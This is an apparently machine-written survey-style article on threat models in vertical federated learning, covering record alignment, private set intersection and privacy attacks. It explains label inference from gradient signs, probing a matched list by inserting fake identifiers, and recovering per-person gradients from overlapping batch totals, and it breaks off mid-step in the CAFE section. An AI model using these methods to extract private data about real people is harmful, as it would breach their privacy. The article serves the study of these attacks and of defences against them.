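# Threat models in vertical federated learning: shared sample indices, honest-but-curious parties, collusion and hidden top models

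## How vertical federated learning works and what its threat models assume

Vertical federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that several organisations hold about the same people or objects, while each organisation keeps its own data. The organisations hold different features. For example, a bank has its customers' income, spending and credit ratings, and an online shop has the browsing and purchase histories of many of the same customers. A model that predicts purchases could use both. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used this example and gave the definition that later papers follow. Google had proposed federated learning three years earlier for a different situation, in which millions of phones train a shared model.

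Interest comes mostly from companies that privacy law prevents from pooling customer records. It is less clear how many of them use the method. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey that many later papers rely on, report fast growth in commercial projects. Their example is the Chinese bank WeBank, which worked with an invoice agency to build risk models for business customers. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, report that very few systems have reached real use. Most of what researchers know about attacks comes from experiments in which they split a public dataset by columns and play all the parties themselves.

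### From negotiation to prediction

Suppose an insurer wants to predict which applicants will make large claims. It has a few features, such as age, and the outcomes of past policies, which serve as labels. A fitness tracker maker has activity data on many of the same people. This example adapts one from Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026). *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* divides the process into negotiation, training and inference (using the finished model). The insurer is the active party, which holds the labels, usually runs the training and receives the predictions. The tracker maker is a passive party, which contributes features but has no labels. There can be several passive parties, and the original example also includes a healthcare centre.

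During negotiation, the insurer defines the task, gathers the labels and recruits the others. The parties agree on what each will gain, what kind of models they will use and how they will train them. They also commit to taking part in both training and later predictions. The insurer does not have to reveal what it is predicting, so the tracker maker may know only that it is supplying activity data to a model.

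Next, the parties match their records, a step called alignment. They typically run private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the identifiers they have in common without revealing the others. They then put their tables in the same order, so that row 4,017, for example, describes the same person in the insurer's table and the tracker maker's. This common list of identifiers or row numbers is the shared index, and all later messages refer to it.

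Training proceeds in small batches of rows. The insurer picks a batch and sends the row numbers to the other parties. Each party k has a bottom model G_k, which it keeps to itself and runs on its own features. For one person, with features x_k, it computes

h_k = G_k(x_k)

The result h_k is the embedding, a vector of numbers that no longer looks like step counts or heart rates. The tracker maker sends it to the insurer. The insurer computes an embedding from its own features if it has any, and feeds all K embeddings into the top model F, the part that combines them into a prediction:

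ŷ = F(h_1, ..., h_K)

It then compares the prediction ŷ with the true label y through a loss function L(ŷ, y), which is large when the prediction is bad. Over N training records the parties are jointly trying to minimise the average loss,

(1/N) Σ_i L(F(h_i,1, ..., h_i,K), y_i)

where h_i,k is party k's embedding of record i.

To reduce the loss, every model has to change a little, and only the insurer has what it takes to work out how. It adjusts the top model first. For each party it then computes the returned gradient,

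g_k = ∂L/∂h_k

which has one entry for every entry of the embedding and gives the rate at which the loss would change if that entry changed. The tracker maker could not compute this alone, since the calculation needs the label, the top model and everybody else's embeddings. Once it has g_k, though, it can finish the job with the chain rule. Writing θ_k for the adjustable parameters of its bottom model, it computes

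∂L/∂θ_k = g_k · ∂h_k/∂θ_k

averages this over the batch, and moves θ_k a small step in the opposite direction. The parties repeat the cycle until the loss stops falling. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, write the procedure out record by record, and this brings out a detail that matters for security: in the unprotected version the tracker maker receives a separate gradient for every person in the batch. The averaging happens afterwards, on its own machines.

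The insurer sees every party's embedding for each row, along with the labels and the predictions. The tracker maker sees the row numbers, its own embeddings and the gradients returned for them. It does not see the labels, the top model, or anything the healthcare centre sends or receives. Some designs add a coordinator, a third party that relays messages or manages encryption keys. Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, also allow for a top model on a trusted server, in which case the server sees the embeddings too.

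Prediction repeats the forward half of the cycle. When someone applies for a policy, the insurer sends that person's identifier to the other parties, collects fresh embeddings and runs the top model. Because no party can predict alone, a passive party takes part in every decision for as long as the model is in service. The insurer cannot easily exclude a party it suspects, since doing so typically means rebuilding the whole system, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

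### Trainable and fixed top models

The top model F can be a neural network that the insurer trains along with everything else, or a fixed rule that adds the parties' outputs and converts the sum into a probability. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call the trainable version splitVFL and the fixed version aggVFL (for "aggregate"). *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the names the same way, as does *LEA* (2026), a paper on label inference attacks, in which a passive party recovers the active party's labels. But *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the names according to whether the active party has features of its own, so its "aggVFL" has a trainable top model. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

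The difference matters because a fixed rule can let a party infer labels from the gradients it receives. Suppose each party's embedding is a single number, and the fixed rule adds the numbers and passes the sum s through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any number into a probability. If the insurer's number for one customer is 0.5 and the tracker maker's is 0.9, the sum is 1.4 and the predicted probability of a claim, ŷ, is about 0.80. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the returned gradient is ŷ − y, where the label y is 1 if the customer claimed and 0 if not. The tracker maker receives about −0.20 in the first case and +0.80 in the second, so it can tell the label from the gradient's sign.

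When the top model is a trainable network, the same error signal passes through weights that the tracker maker does not know before it comes back, so the sign of any one entry no longer directly reveals the label. The survey by Liu and colleagues puts the accuracy of direct label inference at up to 100% when the top model is a fixed rule such as softmax, the version of the sigmoid for more than two classes. Saying that "the top model is hidden" therefore means much less in a system with a fixed rule, because the rule has no secret weights.

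### How horizontal federated learning differs

In horizontal federated learning, the parties have the same features for different records. Yang and colleagues give the example of two regional banks that keep the same kinds of data on customers who hardly overlap. Each party can train a complete model on its own records. It sends its model parameters or updates to a server, which averages them with those of the other parties and sends the result back. At the end, every party has the same full model and can use it without the others.

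In vertical federated learning, the parties exchange embeddings and gradients, and each ends up with a fragment of the model that is useless without the rest. The parties also tend to be a few organisations rather than many phones. Yu and colleagues conclude that vertical learning generally leaks more than horizontal learning. A horizontal update combines many records, and the server then combines the updates, whereas an embedding is computed from one person's data and the shared index links it to that person. The parties also send embeddings at every training step and for every prediction. Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi (2024), in *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning*, rate the risk of identity leakage as high in vertical learning and absent in horizontal learning, since only vertical parties have to match their records.

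According to Yang and colleagues, the threat model for a horizontal system typically treats the participants as trusted and the server as the possible attacker. In a vertical system, any participant could be an attacker, including the one that acts as the server, which has a commercial interest in the data.

### What a threat model specifies

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. All three must be specified before anyone can judge whether an attack works.

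Yu and colleagues sort privacy attacks by goal. In label inference, a passive party tries to learn the labels, as when the tracker maker tries to find out which of its users made claims. In feature inference, the attacker, usually the active party, tries to recover another party's feature values. In model extraction, a party tries to build a working copy of another party's part of the model. An attacker may also want to change the predictions rather than learn anything, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden link between a trigger and a prediction the attacker chooses.

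What an attacker can do depends on whether it follows the protocol. An honest-but-curious party, which many papers call semi-honest, follows the protocol exactly but tries to infer private data from what it sees. It can store every message, run any analysis on its own machines, and combine the results with data from elsewhere. A malicious party may depart from the protocol. The tracker maker might send altered embeddings or train its bottom model towards a different objective, and a malicious insurer might send back false gradients. But Yu and colleagues observe that the attacker usually still has to keep the joint model accurate, or the other parties will notice.

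Collusion means that two or more parties pool what they see or coordinate what they send. Parties can collude while following the protocol, but the literature does not always separate collusion from breaking the protocol. *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (Hardy, Henecka and colleagues, 2017) includes the absence of collusion in its definition of honest-but-curious. In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020), every party is semi-honest, but the active party may still collude with passive ones. In the strongest version, all parties but one collude against the remaining party. A proof of security against "semi-honest parties" therefore covers different situations under these two definitions.

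Papers differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. By default, it has its own data, its bottom model and the messages it receives. Many attacks need more, such as a few labelled records or the number of classes. In *HASSLE* (2025), a paper on hijacking predictions, the attacker knows the number of classes and the identifier of one training record with the label it wants to force. It might have obtained that identifier by phishing or with stolen credentials. In their study of label inference, Liu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the label categories and can buy or negotiate for a small amount of labelled data. Zhao and colleagues object to such assumptions because the active party has no obligation to disclose the task. If the tracker maker does not know that the model concerns insurance claims, it cannot look for people who have claimed. This objection is strong when the insurer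 is secretive. It is weaker when a contract or regulator reveals the task, or when the task is easy to guess, as it probably is for a fitness company that signs an agreement with an insurer.

Threat models also differ in whether they include outsiders. Yu and colleagues consider only participants. They hold that membership inference, which means trying to discover whether a given person is in the training data, does not apply to vertical learning because participants already learn this during alignment. Jin and colleagues do defend against membership inference, by outsiders who watch the released outputs or query the finished model. These positions are compatible because alignment reveals the list of common customers only to the participants.

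### The four usual assumptions

The attacker in the label inference study by Liu and colleagues has a shared sample index, follows the protocol, works alone and can learn nothing about the top model's structure, size or parameters. These four assumptions are close to the standard ones. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of label inference, reports that passive parties are assumed "in most cases" to be honest but curious and not to collude, and adds that they cannot change the order of their records. The reasons for accepting the four assumptions differ, and some are better than others.

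Papers usually cover alignment in a sentence or two. Jin and colleagues, who work at Visa Research, assume that records match one to one and "see the data alignment phase as orthogonal to the problem addressed". This is reasonable when designing a training protocol, but it leaves out what the parties learn about each other's customers while matching and what happens when the matching goes wrong. In 2017, Hardy and colleagues had already criticised work that took the correspondence between rows as known in advance, since identifiers often change or contain errors. Wu and colleagues later tried to measure how often exact matching is possible. They sampled 1,000 databases at a time from a large public corpus built from Wikidata, treated each database as a party, and looked at the pairs with some link between them. Only 0.2% of these pairs matched completely, and another 3.5% matched in part.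 These figures may not apply to banks and insurers, because customer files, unlike Wikidata tables, can use a phone number as a common key. Even with such a key, two customer lists will rarely coincide, and the parties have to discard the unmatched records or fill in the missing data.

The assumption of honest behaviour goes back at least to the founding papers. Yang and colleagues write that a vertical system "typically assumes honest-but-curious participants". Hardy and colleagues defended the assumption on the grounds that both data providers have an incentive to compute an accurate model. That holds when both use the result, but a tracker maker that receives a fee for its data gains nothing from accurate underwriting and might gain something from having its own customers accepted. Jin and colleagues judge that the reputational and legal consequences of cheating outweigh the likely gains,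 but they make this argument only about the servers that run their protocol, and simply assume the same good behaviour of the parties that supply the data. The argument also depends on a fair chance of getting caught. The insurer has no direct way to check whether an embedding, which is a list of numbers, has been altered, so deterrence is probably weaker here than in most dealings between companies.

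*FedAdOb* (2024), a paper on a defence that obscures the exchanged messages, uses typical wording to rule out collusion, assuming that all parties are "semi-honest and do not collude with each other". With only an insurer and a tracker maker, this assumption excludes almost nothing, since two colluding parties would have no one left to attack. It matters when a coordinator holds the decryption keys, or when a third data provider, such as the healthcare centre, joins. The healthcare centre and the insurer may well have other business with each other, and a protocol that protects the tracker maker from each of them separately may not protect it from both together.

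The last assumption is usually stated as in *HASSLE*, where the attacker "is agnostic to the top model parameters and architectures". The system's design partly supports this assumption, since the insurer owns the top model and the protocol never requires it to send the model to anyone. But every gradient returned to a passive party has passed through the top model, so that party receives thousands of small measurements of how the model responds to its embeddings. How much it can learn from them has to be tested empirically, and also depends on the other assumptions, especially whether the attacker can use the shared index to link each gradient to a known person.

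### Levels of protection

Systems also differ in how much of the exchange they leave readable. Liu and colleagues define five levels in their survey, and each level from P-2 upwards keeps the protections of the one before it.

| Level | What the system protects | What parties can still see |
|---|---|---|
| P-0 | Features, but not labels, or not models | The labels, or the top model or another party's bottom model |
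| P-1 | Each party's raw data, labels and models | Embeddings and returned gradients in readable form |
| P-2 | Also the messages between parties | Each party's own model and its gradients, combined over a batch |
| P-3 | Also all other information from training | Each party's own finished bottom or top model |
| P-4 | Also the finished models | Predictions only |

The insurer and the tracker maker's training step is at P-1, the basic level. At P-2, the tracker maker can no longer read the gradient for each customer, only the total for its own bottom model over a batch. Yu and colleagues use the top three levels, which they call S-1 to S-3.

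Moving up the table removes material that attackers use but requires more computation. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists label inference attacks against P-2 and P-3 as well as P-1. At P-3, a passive party can still fine-tune its trained bottom model on a handful of labelled records to predict the remaining labels.

The levels rank systems only by how much information they expose, so a system that reveals only predictions can still accept a false embedding. According to the survey, most work at P-3 assumes honest-but-curious parties. The levels also leave out alignment, which the survey treats as a separate step, noting that standard private set intersection still reveals the common identifiers. An insurer and a tracker maker could run a P-4 system in which neither sees a gradient or a trained weight, and the tracker maker would still have learned from alignment which of its users are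 the insurer's customers.

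## How records are matched, and what the matching reveals

A private clinic wants to predict which patients will fail to pay their bills, and a bank has agreed to contribute data on income and spending. Before they can train a model, they have to find the people they have in common, and neither wants to hand over its full list. Hashing their customers' phone numbers and comparing the resulting scrambled codes would not keep the lists private, because the hash formula is public and there are few enough phone numbers that the bank could hash all of them and look up each code the clinic sends. Private set intersection (PSI) prevents this by having each party also scramble the codes with its own secret key.

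### Private set intersection, step by step

*PPContactTracing* (2020) credits Meadows with the first PSI protocol, which dates from 1986. *Bifrost* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version based on the same idea. The example below follows the steps in *Bifrost* but uses small whole numbers instead of points on an elliptic curve.

The bank's customers are Ana, Ben, Carla and David. The clinic's patients are Ben, David and Eve. Both parties use the same public hash function to turn each identifier into a number x. The bank picks the secret key 3 and the clinic picks 5. To mask a number, a party raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. The order of masking doesn't affect the result, because (x^3)^5 and (x^5)^3 are both x^15.

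| Person | On whose list | Hashed, x | Masked by the bank, x^3 | Masked by the clinic, x^5 | Masked by both, x^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bank | 2 | 8 | | 16 |
| Ben | Both | 3 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Carla | Bank | 4 | 18 | | 3 |
| David | Both | 6 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Eve | Clinic | 8 | | 16 | 2 |

1. The bank masks its list and sends 8, 4, 18, 9.
2. The clinic masks these numbers again and returns 16, 12, 3, 8, in the same order. It also masks its own list, shuffles it and sends 16, 2, 13.
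3. The bank masks the clinic's numbers with its own key and gets 2, 8, 12.
4. The bank compares the two lists of doubly masked numbers. It finds 12 and 8 on both, in the second and fourth places of its own list, so the common customers are Ben and David. It tells the clinic, and both put their tables in the same order.

The remaining number, 2, belongs to someone who is not on the bank's list. To find out who, the bank would have to apply the clinic's key to its guesses. With a divisor of 23 it could try every key, but real systems use groups of numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out a key from masked values. The bank can therefore check a guess only by adding that person to its own list before the protocol starts.

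The method is fast enough for large customer files. Angelou, Benaissa and colleagues published an open-source library with *Asymmetric Private Set Intersection with Applications to Contact Tracing* (2020) and matched 100,000 identifiers against a million on one cloud machine. Preparing the larger list took about three minutes, and the rest took 41 seconds. *PyVertical* (2021), a framework for vertical federated learning, uses a protocol of this kind to align records.

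The same library has a setting for uses that need only a count. The clinic then returns the bank's numbers sorted by size (3, 8, 12, 16), and the bank can see that two match but not which two. Vertical training needs more than a count because the parties have to line up their rows.

### What the two parties learn about each other's customers

PSI keeps the people outside the overlap private, but the bank now knows that Ben and David are patients of the clinic, and the clinic knows that they are customers of the bank. If the clinic entered its complete list, the bank also knows that Ana and Carla are not patients.

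Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership*, argue that this disclosure keeps many organisations from using vertical learning, because hospitals and banks are not allowed to reveal who their patients and account holders are. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *IDCloak*, make the same objection to most existing methods of joining several parties' tables. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since one company's customers are often another's advertising targets.

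The harm from this disclosure depends on what being in the dataset reveals about a person. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives addiction treatment as a case where membership is sensitive in itself, whatever the columns contain. Membership in a national census reveals nothing, because everyone is included, and being a customer of a bank that serves most of a country's adults reveals little. If one party is a small clinic that treats a single condition, however, the overlap amounts to a list of diagnoses.

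The overlap between the bank's and the clinic's records becomes the training set, so both know who is in it. Membership inference is therefore useful only to outsiders, such as a data broker that queries the finished model. Even if the bank and the clinic train on only part of the overlap, they can tell which part from the row numbers in each batch. Adding noise to the embeddings, gradients or predictions cannot hide membership from them.

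### Protecting the smaller party

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Asymmetrical Vertical Federated Learning*, observe that one party often has more to lose than the other. They call a party weak if it holds less than about 32% of all the people on either list. In their standard case, the weak party also has the labels, as the clinic does here. Their protocol hides the clinic's patients from the bank by adding other people to the overlap.

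Suppose the bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are patients. The parties mask both lists twice, much as before, but this time the clinic makes the comparison. It picks out the 1,000 masked entries that match, adds randomly chosen entries from the bank's list, and sends back the mixture. The parties then remove their masks in turn, and the bank ends up with a padded list that contains all the patients and many other people. A security number λ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of padding:

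(size of padded list) / (size of true overlap) = (size of bank's list / size of true overlap)^λ

With λ = 0 there is no padding, and the bank learns the exact overlap, as in ordinary PSI. With λ = 0.5 the ratio is the square root of 1,000, or about 32, so the bank sees about 31,600 names, each with a 1 in 32 chance of belonging to a patient. With λ = 1 the padded list is the bank's entire customer list, so the bank learns nothing new about who the patients are.

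The parties then train on the padded list. In the logistic regression that Liu, Zhang and Wang use as their example, the clinic sends the bank an encrypted error term φ_i for every person i. This term is the label minus the current prediction for a patient, and zero for anyone else. The bank cannot tell an encrypted zero from any other encrypted number. It computes its gradient as Σ φ_i x_i, where x_i are its features for person i. The padding adds zero to this sum, so the parties get the same model they would have trained on the true overlap.

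Liu, Zhang and Wang tested this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The strong party had half the pixels of every image, and the weak party had the other half for 10,000 of them. The training curves were almost identical for five values of λ from 0 to 1. This confirms the algebra, but the experiment did not test privacy, and the paper gives no running times. The padding must add computation, because at λ = 0.5 the clinic in the example has to encrypt 32 times as many error terms in every round. The protection is also limited by the size of the overlap. In the MNIST set-up, one in six of the strong party's records was in the overlap, so even at λ = 1 a random guess that a record was shared would be right one time in six.

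A more serious limit is that the protection is one-sided. As Sun and colleagues point out, one party still learns the exact overlap. The clinic learns more than it would from ordinary PSI, because it removes the last mask from the padded list and so reads the names of about 30,600 bank customers who are not its patients. During training, the bank also sends it an unencrypted partial score for each of these customers, computed from their income and spending. Liu, Zhang and Wang justify the asymmetry by arguing that a very large company's customers are "almost all citizens", so being a customer is no secret. This is a fair argument about names when the large party is a national phone network, but it is weaker for a bank with a tenth of the market and does not apply to the scores.

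### Training on the union of both lists

Sun and colleagues at ByteDance designed a protocol to protect both parties. It produces a code for every person on either list instead of finding the people on both. Using three secret keys each, the parties mask and shuffle the lists several times. Each party can then recognise the codes of its own people but cannot tell whether those people are also on the other party's list.

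The two short lists above would produce five codes, and the bank would recognise four of them and the clinic three. When Ben's code comes up in a batch, the bank sends an embedding of his real features and the clinic uses his real label. For Ana, the bank's embedding is real, but the clinic has no label and has to make one up. For Eve, the bank has to make up the features. Sun and colleagues prove that, from the matching, an honest-but-curious party learns only the sizes of the two lists and of their overlap.

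The proof covers only the matching. After that, secrecy depends on whether the invented data look real. Sun and colleagues tested this on Criteo, a set of about 45 million advertising records labelled by whether the user clicked, using an attack that sorts embeddings or gradients into two clusters and treats the outliers as fake. They scored the attack by AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random fake record as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 means guessing. The AUC was 0.98 when the passive party invented embeddings from random numbers, but 0.51 when it copied the features of a randomly chosen real customer.

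Labels were harder to fake. Only a quarter of Criteo records are clicks, so Sun and colleagues labelled every missing record "no click". The attack on the gradients scored 0.58. Drawing each label at random according to the model's predictions lowered the score to 0.51 but made the model less accurate. The extra negative labels also make the model underestimate the probability of a click, so the parties have to shift its outputs to correct for this.

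The synthetic records carry no useful information, so they dilute the real ones. Sun and colleagues measured how much the model's AUC dropped compared with training on the real overlap alone. When 5% of each party's data was synthetic, the drop was 0.08%. At 50%, where only a quarter of the rows were real on both sides, it was 1.3%, and at 95% it was 5.1%.

Training also takes longer, because it covers the union of the lists. With a million bank customers and 1,000 patients, all of them on the bank's list, the parties would process a million rows instead of the 1,000 that ordinary PSI would leave, and the clinic would have to invent 99.9% of the labels. Sun and colleagues suggest that the larger party use only a sample of its records. The method works much better for parties of similar size with a large overlap than for a clinic and a national bank. The rule for labels also works only when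 the task has two outcomes and one of them is rare.

If every invented label is negative, any record with a positive label must be real. A bank that infers that Ben failed to pay his bill therefore also learns that he is a patient. On data like Criteo's, a party that could infer labels reliably could identify up to a quarter of the true overlap. Random labels would avoid this problem but would reduce accuracy by the amount Sun and colleagues measured.

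Even if the parties hide the overlap during training, prediction requests can reveal it later. To get a prediction for Ben, the clinic must request the bank's embedding of him. The bank then learns that Ben is a patient, unless the clinic mixes its requests with decoys.

Newer protocols hide the matched rows from both parties without using invented data. In *Bifrost*, the two parties shuffle the masked lists so that each knows only half of the reordering. They can then see which positions match without knowing who is in them. Each gets a random-looking share of the joined table, and the contents can be read only by combining both shares. Both parties learn only the number of rows. *IDCloak* extends this kind of join to more than two parties, and its guarantee holds even if all but one of them collude. These joins require a lot of computation. An earlier protocol of this type took 54 hours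 and sent 774 GB to join 100 GB of data over a long-distance connection. *Bifrost* was 2.5 to 22 times faster than that protocol in tests. Because nobody can read the joined table, the parties also have to train on secret shares, which takes far more resources than exchanging readable embeddings.

### How often exact matching is possible

Masking removes any resemblance between identifiers. If the bank has Ben's old phone number, its code for him is unrelated to the clinic's, and PSI misses him. All the protocols so far therefore need identifiers that agree exactly. The Wikidata study by Wu and colleagues, which drew its samples from 100,000 databases, found that most pairs of databases had no records that were identical on the columns they shared.

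| Shared columns | Identical records | Share of pairs | Wu and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All | 0.2% | Precise |
| Yes | Some | 3.5% | Semi-precise |
| Yes | None | 70.9% | Fuzzy |
| No | None | 25.4% | Latent |

These figures are probably too low as an estimate for companies. A company looks for a partner that it expects to share customers with, but the study paired databases at random. It counted two databases as potential partners if they shared a column or were linked by a chain of other databases with shared columns. By this standard, each sample of 1,000 databases fell into only three or four groups, so a database of clinical trials could be a potential partner for one about sport. The tables are also short, averaging 118 rows, and a shared column may hold something like a country, which doesn't identify individuals.

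One difference has the opposite effect. The tables all come from Wikidata, which is likely to record a name the same way throughout, whereas two companies collect their customers' details separately, sometimes years apart, and make different typing errors.

The 0.2% figure also counts only pairs in which every record matches, which is stricter than PSI requires. Parties willing to discard their unmatched records need only a partial match, and 3.7% of pairs had at least that. The 0.2% figure may also be too high, because pairing 1,000 databases in every combination includes pairing each with itself. These self-pairs make up 0.1% of the total, so if they were counted, they would account for about half of the full matches.

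The study is more persuasive when the records describe things rather than people. Wu and colleagues give houses, routes and products as examples of records without a common identifier. Two property companies, for instance, may record coordinates for the same house that differ by a few metres. The simplest remedy is to pair each record with the most similar one on the other side and train as usual, but this discards the information in other close matches. FedSim keeps several candidates for each record and gives the model their similarity scores as an extra feature. FeT does something comparable for more than two parties. Both work with simple numerical keys, and matching on text or images remains an open problem. Wu and colleagues know of no method for pairs of parties with no shared columns, such as a bank and a Bitcoin company whose customers are anonymous.

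A simpler improvement for customer files is to match on more than one identifier. Buddhavarapu, Case and colleagues (2023), in *Delegated Multi-key Private Matching for Compute*, developed a protocol of this kind at Meta to raise match rates. A patient who has changed phone number can still be matched by email address. But each extra identifier also adds a chance of linking the wrong people, such as a married couple who share an email account.

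### Wrong matches and multiple matches

A wrong match misinforms the parties. The bank, for example, may believe that someone who has never visited the clinic is a patient there. A wrong match also gives the model a training example that combines one person's spending with another person's unpaid bill. *Private set intersection (PSI)*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists people "included by mistake" among the risks, along with people the matching leaves out.

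Hardy and colleagues were the first to formally study how such errors affect a model. *Entity Resolution and Federated Learning get a Federated Resolution* (2018) develops the theory for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The errors that matter most link people in different classes. If the parties confuse two patients who both paid their bills, the combined record has some wrong features but the right label. If only one of them paid, the model learns to associate some features with the wrong label.

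The same work proves a more reassuring result for linear models. Under the theorem's conditions, if a model trained on perfectly matched data would classify someone correctly by a large margin, a model trained on the imperfect matches will also classify that person correctly. A large margin means that the person's total is far from the threshold. Extra features tend to widen margins, so adding a partner's data may partly compensate for the errors made in matching it. The guarantee does not cover the neural networks in most attack papers, which may be less tolerant of these errors.

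A clinic may also have several rows for one person, such as one per visit. *Secure Machine Learning over Relational Data* (2021) notes that earlier work considered only tables where each identifier occurs once on each side, and gives protocols for more general joins. A simple join repeats Ben's bank record for each of his five visits, so he counts five times in the average loss. If the bank can see the repeated rows, it also learns how often he went to the clinic. The clinic can avoid both problems by summarising his visits in one row before matching, but the model then loses the detail of the individual visits.

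### Invented customers and repeated counts

Everything so far assumes that the parties enter their real lists. If the bank wants to know whether a job applicant is a patient, it can add the applicant's phone number to its customer list, run the protocol correctly, and check whether the number is in the overlap. The clinic sees only masked numbers, so it cannot notice the addition. A protocol secure against malicious parties would not help, because it guarantees a correct result for whatever lists the parties enter. Google's *Private Join and Compute*, an open-source program that adds up values over an overlap, has the same gap. Google warns in its documentation that the protocol does not check whether the input is real, and recommends asking beforehand whether either party has an incentive to lie.

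In vertical learning, a person falsely added to one party's list becomes a row in the training set if the other party has a matching record. If the clinic adds public figures to its patient list, the bank will send it an embedding of each matched person's finances at every training step. If the bank adds the job applicant, it will receive gradients that depend on whether the applicant paid the clinic's bills. A party that adds false entries during alignment can therefore get information about people who should not be in the training set, even if it then follows the training protocol exactly.

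The ICO recommends validating the inputs and having an independent auditor check them. Checking inputs is harder than auditing code because the auditor needs evidence that each person on the list is a real customer.

Protocols that hide who is in the overlap usually still reveal its size, and an attacker can learn a good deal from a series of counts. Suppose the bank runs the protocol twice, adding one person to its list the second time, while the clinic's list stays the same. If the count rises from 1,000 to 1,001, that person is a patient. Falzon and Tang note in *Learning from Functionality Outputs* that security models for such protocols do not usually consider what the permitted output reveals.

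More efficient attacks test people in groups. Jiang, Du and Yan (2023), in *AnonPSI*, give an example with eight targets and two queries. The attacker first submits all eight and learns that three are members. If it then submits four of them, it learns anyone's status only when the four include no members or all three. That happens one time in seven and reveals the status of four people, so the attacker identifies 0.57 people on average. If it submits two instead, it learns the status of both when the count is zero or two, which happens 46% of the time, for an average of 0.93. Jiang and colleagues built an algorithm that picks the best group size at each step.

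*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) had earlier shown that attackers do better still if they know which people are more likely to be members. In a contact-tracing scenario, the paper's attack found an average of 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs of the protocol. Advertising companies might run that many comparisons in a few weeks, but a bank and a clinic that realign their records once a month would need eleven years. Large-scale attacks of this kind are therefore a smaller worry in vertical learning, although the attack on a single person needs only two runs.

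Parties can limit the number of runs, and the ICO advises writing such limits into the data-sharing agreement. It also suggests stopping the protocol when the overlap is very small, and adding noise with differential privacy, which bounds how much any one person can affect the output. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) describes how to add this noise without changing the protocol, by having both parties add dummy identifiers from a shared pool to their lists before matching. The construction assumes honest-but-curious parties. It also makes auditing harder, because the auditor has to distinguish legitimate padding from invented customers used as probes.

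## What the shared index gives an attacker during training

The clinic and the bank use the shared index at every training step. When the clinic, as the active party, picks a batch, say rows 12, 407 and 951, the bank has to return embeddings for the same three rows. If the bank picked its own rows, nearly every training example would be mismatched. The two could instead generate the row numbers from a common random seed, which saves a message, but both would still know which rows are in the batch.

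In some systems, a server chooses the records for each batch. *CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls distributing row numbers an inevitable step of vertical training and points out that it lets the server control which records go into a batch.

Row numbers also let each party link messages from different training steps. Over 50 passes through the data, the bank receives 50 gradients for row 407 and the clinic receives 50 embeddings, and both know from the matching that row 407 is David. This weakens defences that add fresh random noise to each message, because a party can average the messages about David. Averaging 50 of them shrinks independent noise about sevenfold (the square root of 50), although the average is less exact because the models change between passes.

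### Separating a total into individual values

Some systems let an observer see only the total gradient for a batch. An observer who knows who was in each batch can compare the totals of overlapping batches, which may reveal information about one person even when each total covers 40 people.

Take a training set of three people and batches of two. Keep the model fixed, so that each person contributes the same amount every time, and treat the contributions as single numbers: a for Ben, b for David and c for Farah. The observer sees three totals:

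a + b = 5
a + c = 4
b + c = 3

Adding the three totals gives 2(a + b + c) = 12, so the three contributions add up to 6. Subtracting each total from 6 gives c = 1, b = 2 and a = 3. The observer has a separate value for each person, and the shared index ties each value to a name.

Without the batch lists, the observer would have only the numbers 5, 4 and 3. In a case this small, it could still work out that the contributions are 1, 2 and 3 if it knew that every pair had appeared once, but it could not tell whose was whose. With 800 records and batches of 40, there are more than 10^67 possible batches, far too many for the observer to guess the right one.

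The lists don't always help. If every batch contains all three people, the observer sees the same total, 6, each time. If the clinic always puts Ben and David in the same batch, the observer can't separate their contributions. If the model changes between steps, Ben's contribution differs between the first total and the second, so the observer can no longer combine the equations exactly.

### How CAFE reconstructs training data

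CAFE, short for "catastrophic data leakage in vertical federated learning", applies this arithmetic to neural networks. Earlier attacks, such as deep leakage from gradients (DLG), start with random images, compute the gradient they would produce, and adjust the images until that gradient matches the observed one. In a large batch, many wrong sets of images produce the right total gradient. Knowing which samples are in each batch rules out most of these sets, because the images have to fit the totals of many overlapping batches.

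The attacker is an honest-but-curious server. It sends the current model to all the parties, picks the batches, and receives each batch's gradient for every model parameter. The attack targets the network's first fully connected layer, where each unit computes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs and adds a constant, the bias. The layer's inputs for record n are written h_n. The training set has N records, each batch has K, and s[n] is 1 if record n is in the batch and 0 if not.

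**Step 1** recovers v_n, record n's contribution to the gradient at the layer's outputs. Each bias feeds straight into its unit's output, so the batch gradient for the biases b_1 is simply the sum of v_n over the records in the batch. The server starts with random guesses for all N records and adjusts them over many batches to minimise

F_1 = ‖ Σ_n s[n] v_n − ∂L/∂b_1 ‖²

This is the three-person example with vectors in place of single numbers. According to the paper's first theorem, if K < N and the model stays fixed, the average of F_1 over all possible batches has a single minimum, and gradient descent converges to the true values. The condition K < N excludes the case where every batch contains everyone.

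**Step 2** recovers the inputs h_n. The gradient for the layer's weights Θ_1 is a sum of products of h_n and v_n, and the server already knows v_n, so it minimises

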